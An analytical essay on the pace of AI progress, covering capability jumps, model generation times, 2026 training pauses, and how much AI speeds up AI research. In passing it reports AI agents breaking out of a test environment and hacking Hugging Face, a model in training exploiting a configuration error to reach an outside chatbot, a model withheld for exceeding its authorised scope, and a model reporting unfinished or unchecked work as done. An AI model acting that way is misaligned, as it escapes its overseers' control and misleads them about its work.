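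Long projects produce jumps in a similar way. Suppose a project has ten steps, and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole project 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 90% reliability per step, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The improvement from 80% to 95% might look modest on a test of single steps, but on whole projects the agent would go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

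This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can notice mistakes and try again. If an agent with 95% reliability caught half of its mistakes, its success rate on the ten-step project would rise from 60% to 78%. Without any self-correction, the same agent would succeed only 8% of the time on a fifty-step project, so the apparent leap comes later for longer work.

An Anthropic security test shows that the passing mark can determine which model appears to make a leap. In the test, a model receives crashes in the Firefox browser and has to turn them into working attacks. Anthropic ran it with safeguards off and reported both full and partial success.

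| Model | AECI on the same set of tests | Full success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 1.2% | 35.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 70.8% | 86.8% |

Full success leaps between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but partial success rises more between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a logistic scale, full success rises by about 1.5 units per AECI point from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and by about 1.2 from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's large lead on this test is therefore about what one would expect from its 2.8-point lead on AECI.

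### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about larger models a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted them.

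Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. An addition problem with a five-digit answer works like the ten-step project, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with model size.

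Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every sudden gain. Du and colleagues (2024) measured how well models predicted text during pre-training, and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until that measure passed a threshold, even with continuous scores. But sudden gains may be predictable. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. In some cases this allowed them to predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

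### What would show a true leap

The best evidence of a true leap would be a departure from the trend that is larger than the usual scatter and appears on several independent measures. At least one measure should be a continuous score, which gives credit for partial progress, and the harness should stay the same.

Mythos Preview does fairly well by this standard. The AECI has no fixed ceiling, and the model scored 5.8 points above the old line, while Opus 4.7 scored 1 point above it. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview extends only about 3 points below its score. However, Anthropic calculates the interval by repeatedly leaving out a random fifth of its benchmarks, so the interval would not reflect a bias shared by most of the benchmarks.

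Anthropic's tests of AI research ability give some further evidence. Higher results in the table are better, except for forecasting error, where lower is better.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | 16× | 31× | 61× | 70× |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Forecasting a time series (error) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
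| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 85% |

On the last three tests, Opus 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.5 or slightly worse, and then Mythos Preview did much better. On the training-code test, the speedup roughly doubled both times, so Mythos Preview was no exception. (The speedups come from a June rerun in which Anthropic gave every model the same processor. Its earlier result for Mythos Preview was 52×.)

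These tests are not fully independent evidence, since the same company designed and ran them. METR's time horizon would have been a better check, but its tasks were too short to measure Mythos Preview precisely. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend.

The case for a general leap with GPT-6 Astra is weaker. Its gain on ARC-AGI-3 was enormous, but its September score of 166 on the public ECI was about in line with the existing trend. Astra may have improved sharply at learning unfamiliar games without being far above the trend overall.

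### Ability and usefulness

A small gain in an agent's ability can make it much more useful. Suppose a job would take a researcher four hours, and delegating it to the agent takes one hour of explaining and checking. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the job anyway. With a 20% success rate, delegating takes the researcher 4.2 hours on average, which is longer than doing the job directly. With a 30% success rate, it takes 3.8 hours and so saves time. A modest improvement on many such jobs at once could change how a whole company works within weeks.

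Mythos Preview may have brought something like a leap. Early testers told Anthropic that for the first time they could leave a model alone with a task lasting many hours. An outside partner gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test those four. But the model failed to finish the task, partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The partner also noted that the problem was unusually easy to check.

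First impressions of a model's usefulness can also be too generous. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company investigated, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

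Checking a model's work can use up much of the time that a more capable model saves. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 and found 41 in which the model presented an unverified guess as fact, and 16 in which it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. These rates are low, but a user who doesn't know which reports are wrong has to check all the important ones.

Opus 5 had the highest AECI score Anthropic had measured, but its lead over Mythos 5 was well within the margin of error. Anthropic saw no matching jump in its internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research, and staff adopted the model more slowly than they would have adopted a practical breakthrough.

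In a small experiment, the company gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 had two attempts. In one, it gave up on telling the two targets apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing because it spent hours debugging its own verification system.

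## How short can the cycle between models become?

Since early 2024, a new model has taken first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index about every seven weeks. Each of those models took much longer than that to make, and a training run alone can last three months or more. Companies can release models this often because they work on several at once and get more than one product out of a long training run. But if AI is going to speed up its own development, the interval between releases matters less than the time a better model needs to help produce its successor. That time can probably shrink a lot, though not to zero.

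### From research to release

Research has no clear beginning or end. Teams test possible improvements on small models, and at some point the company chooses a training recipe for its next large model. It then pre-trains the model, post-trains it and tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Finally, managers decide who may use it and with what safeguards.

Only scattered figures exist for how long these stages take. Chan and colleagues estimate three months or more, but don't separate pre-training from post-training. ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI" with its next frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months after training had finished. OpenAI has since started some of this testing earlier. According to its o1 system card, outside experts probed snapshots from different stages of training between early August and mid-September 2024.

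The decision to release GPT-6 Astra took about four weeks. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model might come out late because of its possible hacking abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the safeguards were good enough, and the release began two days later.

| Stage | Known duration | Possible overlap |
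|---|---|---|
| Research | No fixed length | With every other stage |
| Pre-training and post-training | 3 months or more | With work on other models |
| Testing | 6 months (GPT-4); about 6 weeks of outside tests (o1) | With the end of training |
| Decision to release | About 4 weeks (GPT-6 Astra) | With testing |

If a company did these steps one after another, three months of training, six weeks of testing and four weeks of deciding would take more than five months, not counting research. The total is rough because the figures come from different models and years.

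### Several releases from one pre-training run

A developer can put the same pre-trained model through several rounds of post-training and release the result of each round as a new version.

Suppose pre-training takes four months, and each round of post-training and testing takes two. The first version comes out in month 6 and the second in month 8. If the company starts its next pre-training run in month 4, that run ends in month 8, and its first version comes out in month 10. Customers see a new model every two months, though each one comes out at least six months after its pre-training began.

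Anthropic released at least nine major models between November 2025 and November 2026, or about one every six weeks. With training runs of three months or more, some of these models must have overlapped in development or shared a pre-trained model. Version numbers are not a reliable way to tell which ones did. A few weeks after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. OpenAI's pre-training researchers described new ideas of their own behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so its pre-training had probably changed too, even though the number 6.2 might suggest only another round of post-training on the same model.

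Competition makes new models come out even more often. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. Four companies that each released a new model every 28 weeks could produce this pattern if their releases were evenly staggered and each one took the lead. The seven-week figure therefore doesn't show that any one company can go from one generation to the next in seven weeks.

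### Internal use comes before release

A model can have its abilities months before it is released. For example, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. About two months later, OpenAI explained that it had given some staff limited, monitored access to this model, which could work on its own for very long periods. The staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. The model was already doing research-level mathematics, but it was not on any chart of public releases.

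Some models have several release dates. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to ordinary subscribers over the following days, but at first reserved its advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

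A company may also decide not to release a model at all. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later. On a chart of public models, any progress between GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 appears only in November, as part of what looks like a single improvement from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2.

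OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the company's "first externally released model" to reach the High level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. That wording leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier.

The delay between the end of training and release affects the slope of a trend line only if the delay changes. If every model were released three months after training ended, a trend drawn by release date would be three months late but have the right slope. If the delays get shorter, progress looks faster than it was, and if they get longer, it looks slower.

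METR's time horizons show how much release dates can distort the measured pace of progress. The horizon doubled about 5.9 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months apart, so the doubling time was 4.9 months. But GPT-4 had finished training about six months before its release. If GPT-5 waited only two months (a guess, for illustration), the models finished training 33 months apart and the doubling time was 5.6 months. More recently, release dates may make progress look slower than it is, because a company that adds safeguards and withholds models can be further ahead than its releases suggest.

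### Ord's analysis of generation time

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford examines how the length of the cycle affects an intelligence explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls this length the generation time, which is how long the feedback loop takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build.

Many economic models of this feedback treat progress as continuous. Under some assumptions, they produce a singularity, a curve that rises to infinity by a particular date. Hardly anyone expects capability to become infinite, but AI progress might follow such a curve for a while before some limit stops it.

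Ord points out that AI systems improve in separate steps, and each step adds only a finite amount. Capability can therefore grow without limit before a fixed date only if an unlimited number of steps fit in before that date. If *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th cycle and Δ*A*ₙ is the capability it adds, a singularity requires two things:

- The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … must be finite.
- The sum Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … must grow without limit.

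Suppose the first cycle takes 6 months and each later one is 20% shorter than the one before. The total time, 6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + …, never exceeds 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months, however many cycles there are. Now suppose no cycle can take less than 2 months.

| Cycle | Its length with no floor | It ends, with no floor | It ends, with a 2-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | Month 6 | Month 6 |
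| 5 | 2.5 months | Month 20.2 | Month 20.2 |
| 10 | 24 days | Month 26.8 | Month 30.2 |
| 20 | 2.6 days | Month 29.7 | Month 50.2 |
| Unlimited | Approaches zero | Month 30 | Never |

The two-month floor makes no difference for the first five cycles. After that, each cycle takes two months, so the total time is no longer limited to 30 months. The company completes nine cycles in 30 months instead of an unlimited number.

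Nine cycles is still almost twice the five that would fit in the same time at a steady six months each. If every cycle doubled some measure of capability, that measure would grow fourfold a year at the old pace and 64-fold a year at the floor. A floor on cycle length therefore rules out a singularity but not dangerously fast progress. Ord notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's progress every year.

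Cycles that shrink towards zero lead to a singularity only if they shrink quickly enough. Suppose they take 6 months, then 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2, so that the *n*th cycle takes 6/*n* months. The first five cycles finish in under 14 months, much sooner than in the table. Yet this series has no finite total, and the 83rd cycle ends after month 30. A company that had measured only its first five cycles would find this pattern more alarming than the table's, although only the table's leads to a singularity. This is why Ord argues that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about what happens next.

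Larger gains per cycle can't produce a singularity unless cycles also get shorter. If cycles stay at two months while capability multiplies by 2, then 4, then 16, its doubling time falls from two months to one month and then to two weeks. This growth is faster than exponential, but it has no singularity because there are still only six cycles a year. Under the simplest continuous model, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. When Ord accounts for cycle length, faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity becomes the normal case.

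The choice of measure can also mislead. An infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would mean only that a model does that kind of task with perfect reliability, however long the task. The model could still lack creativity or be slow to learn from new experience.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, and describes how an explosion might then unfold. At first, progress is exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles shorten and the growth rate rises. Once cycles reach the minimum, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, and it eventually flattens as the systems approach some capability limit. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

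### Ways round the floor

More efficient training could shorten the training run, the longest stage of the cycle, but the next model would then improve less than if the run stayed the same length. Effective training in a run is roughly efficiency × chips × time. If research doubles efficiency and the number of chips stays the same, a company can make the same model in half the time or put twice as much effective training into the next one. If it shortens the run by 20%, effective training rises by only 60%, because 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

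Repeated post-training avoids the long pre-training run. Chan and colleagues mention both workarounds but consider it unclear how far either can go.

Ord gives a reason to doubt that the fastest improvement loops can sustain progress. An agent can redesign its own harness in seconds, while better pre-training takes months and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The short loops are fast partly because they change so little. An agent that keeps rewriting its harness may find some improvements, but will probably run out of them if the model inside stays the same. Post-training changes the model itself, so its gains should last longer, but the pre-trained model may eventually limit them too.

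Reinforcement learning also slows down as the tasks get longer. A model that practises on one-hour tasks can get feedback and adjust up to 24 times a day, while one that practises on two-day tasks can adjust at most once every two days. Running thousands of attempts at once gives the model more feedback each time, but the feedback doesn't arrive any sooner.

Running several projects in parallel shortens the interval between releases but not the generation time, which is the time between finishing one model and finishing the first model it helped design. Suppose a company starts a three-month training run every month. After the first run ends, the company gets a new model every month. But a model finished in month 3 can influence the design only of runs that start then or later, and the first of those ends in month 6. Each run also gets only about a third of the chips, because three runs are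 under way at once.

The most effective way to shorten the cycle may be to use a model internally before it is ready for customers. Research staff don't need to wait for the company to finish testing the model, write its safeguards and decide on a release. The generation time can therefore be much shorter than the time between public models, which is one reason outsiders can't work it out from release dates.

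This shortcut has limits. OpenAI's mathematics model behaved badly in ways that tests on shorter tasks had not revealed. To find out how an agent behaves over three days of work, testers have to let it work for three days, and repeat the test after each attempted fix. A company that skips these tests would be relying on a model it hasn't properly checked to help build the next one.

### The pauses of 2026

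OpenAI deliberately slowed parts of its work twice in 2026. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that runs programs during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

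The pause was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, more than five weeks after the shutdown.

Some of the slowdown will outlast the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A team that used all its chips to run monitored models could do about 17% less work with them (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83).

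OpenAI reports that in the week after security restrictions on Astra began on 7 August, the computing used for Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, while the computing used for other classes of model rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class work went from about a quarter of all the computing to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

The figures cover only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. The computing used for Astra had already fallen sharply in July, and most of what remained was going into tests of the new safeguards. Still, this is fairly good evidence that restricting one model mostly moves computing to other models. It is less clear how much the restriction slowed research. Researchers may learn nearly as much about the next model from experiments on an older one, or those experiments may just be the best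 available use for idle chips.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 20 September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot over the internet. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The company disclosed this only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access and will do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

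Because this pause also covered internal use, it could interrupt the feedback loop more directly than the July pause. A company that stops training a new model but keeps using its best existing one can continue much of its research.

Neither pause is easy to see in the release dates. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, despite the September pause and the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5.

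If cycles get shorter, a company will lose more progress from a pause of the same length. An eleven-day pause is about 6% of a six-month cycle but 18% of a two-month one, so a company that pauses alone would fall further behind its competitors. Axios described OpenAI's August slowdown as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

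## How much does AI help speed up AI research?

AI helps individual researchers much more than it speeds up AI progress as a whole. In a 2026 survey, technical workers typically estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain.

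### Four kinds of uplift

Uplift is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it, and its size depends on how output is measured. Suppose an agent lets a researcher write eight times as much code and do her tasks in a third of the time. Her uplift is 8 measured by code and 3 measured by speed. It is only 2 measured by the value of her work to her team, because she spends some of the time she saves on an elaborate dashboard she would never have built by hand. It is 1.3 measured by how fast the company's models improve, because she and her colleagues still have to share the same chips.

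Time savings can greatly exaggerate the value of AI when AI changes what people work on. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The whole week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so by this measure the person is 3.9 times as fast, even if nobody needs the website. Time savings can also understate the value of AI, because it makes some useful work possible that nobody could have done before.

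Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, suggests a more precise definition of the researcher speed-up for a whole company. Suppose the company could give up AI and in exchange have all its employees work *X* times as fast at everything, including meetings. The researcher speed-up is the value of *X* at which the company would be indifferent between keeping AI and making the trade. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". Having employees work *X* times as fast is worth more than having *X* times as many of them, because a larger staff has to coordinate and can't always divide up a chain of experiments.

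### Trials and surveys

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents, because the models used were much weaker and some of the developers had little practice with them. The 40-percentage-point gap between the believed and measured effects still matters, because most of the newer evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

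METR began another trial later in 2025, but by then developers were reluctant to work without AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, says this prevented METR from measuring the speedup with a randomised trial. Their reluctance is some evidence that AI had become useful to them, but we can't infer from it how much faster AI made them.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about the value of their work in three ways:

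- How long would last month's work, or something equally valuable, have taken without AI?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median answers to METR's questions about value corresponded to uplifts of between 1.4 and 2. When METR asked about speed, the median was 3. On one of the value questions, respondents gave figures of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

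These answers may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could find public examples of work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

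Anthropic's staff gave higher figures in a March 2026 survey of 130 people in its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude most work people took on only because they had AI, such as unnecessary dashboards, but it can't correct for people's tendency to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

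The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

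### From more code to more research

Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Their study covers software in general, but much of the extra code in AI research may also be of little use.

Even when all the code is useful, faster coding shortens only part of a project, as faster thinking did in the earlier drug example. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them spent coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks, so it is only 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would only be twice as fast.

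Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into a form of it, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same project in the same way. But when code becomes cheap, they may use more of it. For example, they might test five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to test. Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output allows for this with a standard economic formula:

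research output = code^*β* × other work^(1−*β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If *β* is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa tested whether the speedup from AI depends on how well code can replace other work, such as thinking and discussion. He varied the elasticity of substitution, which is low when researchers need both kinds of work and high when one can easily replace the other. He assumed that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

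| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The speed-up in coding depends heavily on how easily code can replace other work (the elasticity), but the researcher speed-up barely changes with it. If code replaces other work easily, researchers spend more of their time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code with a fairly modest gain per hour. If it doesn't, they spend less time coding and more on other work, so the gain per hour must be very large. The estimates of the researcher speed-up agree closely partly by luck, because they are least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

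The assumption that every line is equally valuable is a bigger problem. If AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is only 4.4-fold, and the researcher speed-up is about 2.

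Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. In late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code at Anthropic, code per person was 2.5 times its old level. It was 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later increase probably has another cause.

The code could still hardly matter. Kwa's colleagues at METR produce plenty of such code, including a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. One of them, Nate Rush, suggests that Anthropic may have only about 2.5 times as much real code as before, which would give a researcher speed-up of 1.6 under the simple formula.

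Kwa's own central estimate, which counts only coding agents, is 2.5. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.8. Redwood Research guessed about 1.55 for Mythos Preview, with low confidence. All of these estimates are below the 4 that staff reported, and the disagreement is mostly about how much the extra code is worth. Anthropic could narrow this disagreement by tracking how its researchers' time has shifted between coding and other work.

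### Adding computing power

Researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily make discoveries twice as fast, because they also need chips to run their experiments. Redwood Research uses this rough formula:

pace of research = researcher speed-up^0.55 × computing^0.45

Research goes twice as fast if researchers work twice as fast and have twice the computing power, but only about 2.1 times as fast if they work four times as fast with the same computing power. The exponents behind these estimates are guesses. Redwood considers values between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent on researchers' speed.

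AI progress also depends on how much computing power companies use to train their main models. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to growth in training computing power. On an index that rises 15 points a year, research would contribute 10 points and larger training runs 5. If research went 2.1 times as fast, the index would rise about 26 points a year, roughly 1.75 times the old rate. Doubling the rate to 30 points would take 25 points from research, so research would have to go 2.5 times as fast. By Redwood's formula, researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to achieve this.

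Kwa uses the same exponents but gets 3.5, because he calculates when the pace of research doubles and leaves out the separate contribution of larger training runs. Redwood's figure is more relevant to the pace of AI progress as a whole. Redwood adds that about 8 would be required under the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Anthropic seems to think that doubling the pace of progress would take a much larger uplift than Redwood does. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported an average uplift of about fourfold from its staff poll and estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. It said uplift would have to be "roughly an order of magnitude larger" to double the pace. Redwood takes this to mean about 40-fold and is very sceptical. Under Redwood's own formula, a 40-fold researcher speed-up would make progress about 5.4 times as fast.

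The table compares the researcher speed-ups needed under different assumptions. All the rows hold the computing for experiments constant.

| What doubles | Exponent on researcher speed-up | Researcher speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | 0.55 | 3.5× |
| All AI progress | 0.7 | 3.7× |
| All AI progress | 0.55 | 5.3× |
| All AI progress | 0.3 | 21× |
| All AI progress | 0.25 | about 40× |

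An exponent of about 0.25 would therefore explain Anthropic's figure. That is only slightly below the range Redwood considers plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published its formula, so outsiders can't check whether it used anything similar.

Computing may also be a stricter limit than Redwood's formula allows. Suppose a research project consists of 55% human work and 45% waiting for experiments to run, and nobody can shorten the waiting. Amdahl's law then limits the speed-up to 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, however fast people work. Research must go 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress, so faster researchers alone could never double it. In practice, researchers could probably design smaller experiments or choose better ones, so the limit is unlikely to be quite this strict.

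Redwood and Anthropic may also be measuring different things. Redwood's 5.3 is a true researcher speed-up, while Anthropic's 4 is the answer people gave in a poll. If people who say 4 are really 1.55 times as productive, poll answers might have to reach 40 before the true speed-up reached 5. Redwood accepts that Anthropic may have meant this, but thinks the company should say so.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

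Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI's effect on AI research, which is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In April 2026, the company judged that Mythos Preview was well short of that threshold.

Because the threshold counts only AI's contribution, progress could accelerate a great deal before the company reached it. Kwa gives the example of computing that grows eightfold in two years while researchers become 3.5 times as fast. After each factor is raised to its exponent, the faster researchers double the pace of research and the extra computing multiplies it by about 2.5. Research would then go about five times as fast, but AI's contribution would only just have reached a factor of two. The example leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would slow progress.

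Anthropic reached similar conclusions twice in September. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, it judged the model's ability to speed up internal research to be "in line with current trends". Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The effect was not necessarily small, since Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5× at the time, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

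Anthropic said that outside tests of Opus 5.5 supported its conclusion. METR (2026) describes its part in these tests as a preliminary evaluation, with five tasks and ten business days of access to the model. Such tests can help show whether a model can speed up research, but they are a poor way to measure how much it already has.

METR's longer investigation, published on 5 November, gave a higher estimate. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

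That is just below the threshold, but the comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already used AI. If AI was already making progress 10% faster then, the current speed-up compared with no AI would be 1.8 × 1.1, or about 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

The September and November conclusions may both be reasonable. Data on unreleased Anthropic models raised METR's estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5. A brief doubling also might not count as a sustained one. METR's estimate could be too high because it relies on easily checked tasks and because progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

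Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

METR's result also allows a rough check of the disputed conversion. By Redwood's formula, researchers must be about 4 times as fast for progress to be 1.8 times as fast. Staff claimed a speed-up of 12, which the formula would convert to progress nearly 3 times as fast. An exponent of 0.25 gives about 1.6 instead, which is closer to METR's estimate. So Anthropic's conversion may work reasonably well for poll answers, even if it is far too pessimistic about true speed-ups. METR's range is wide enough that all of these remain possible.

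There is less sign of such a rapid change at OpenAI. Naam interprets the internal data discussed earlier as showing that agents there have improved only slowly at real research tasks. Those data describe the jobs researchers gave to agents, not how fast OpenAI's models were improving, so they don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. But they are a reason not to assume that progress has doubled at every company.

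## Could the acceleration sustain itself?

AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if better AI systems add research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. Some historical estimates suggest that this would happen once AI did all the research, but they are very uncertain, and they suggest the opposite if faster research also needs more computing. For now, AI does only part of the work, and a rough calculation puts today's feedback at a little over half the strength needed to sustain itself.

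### A model of the feedback

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that this may not follow, because each new machine could be harder to improve than the last.

Economists often study this problem with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. For AI, it looks like this:

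d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is the amount of research labour, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast efficiency rises. The model is easier to understand if we divide both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

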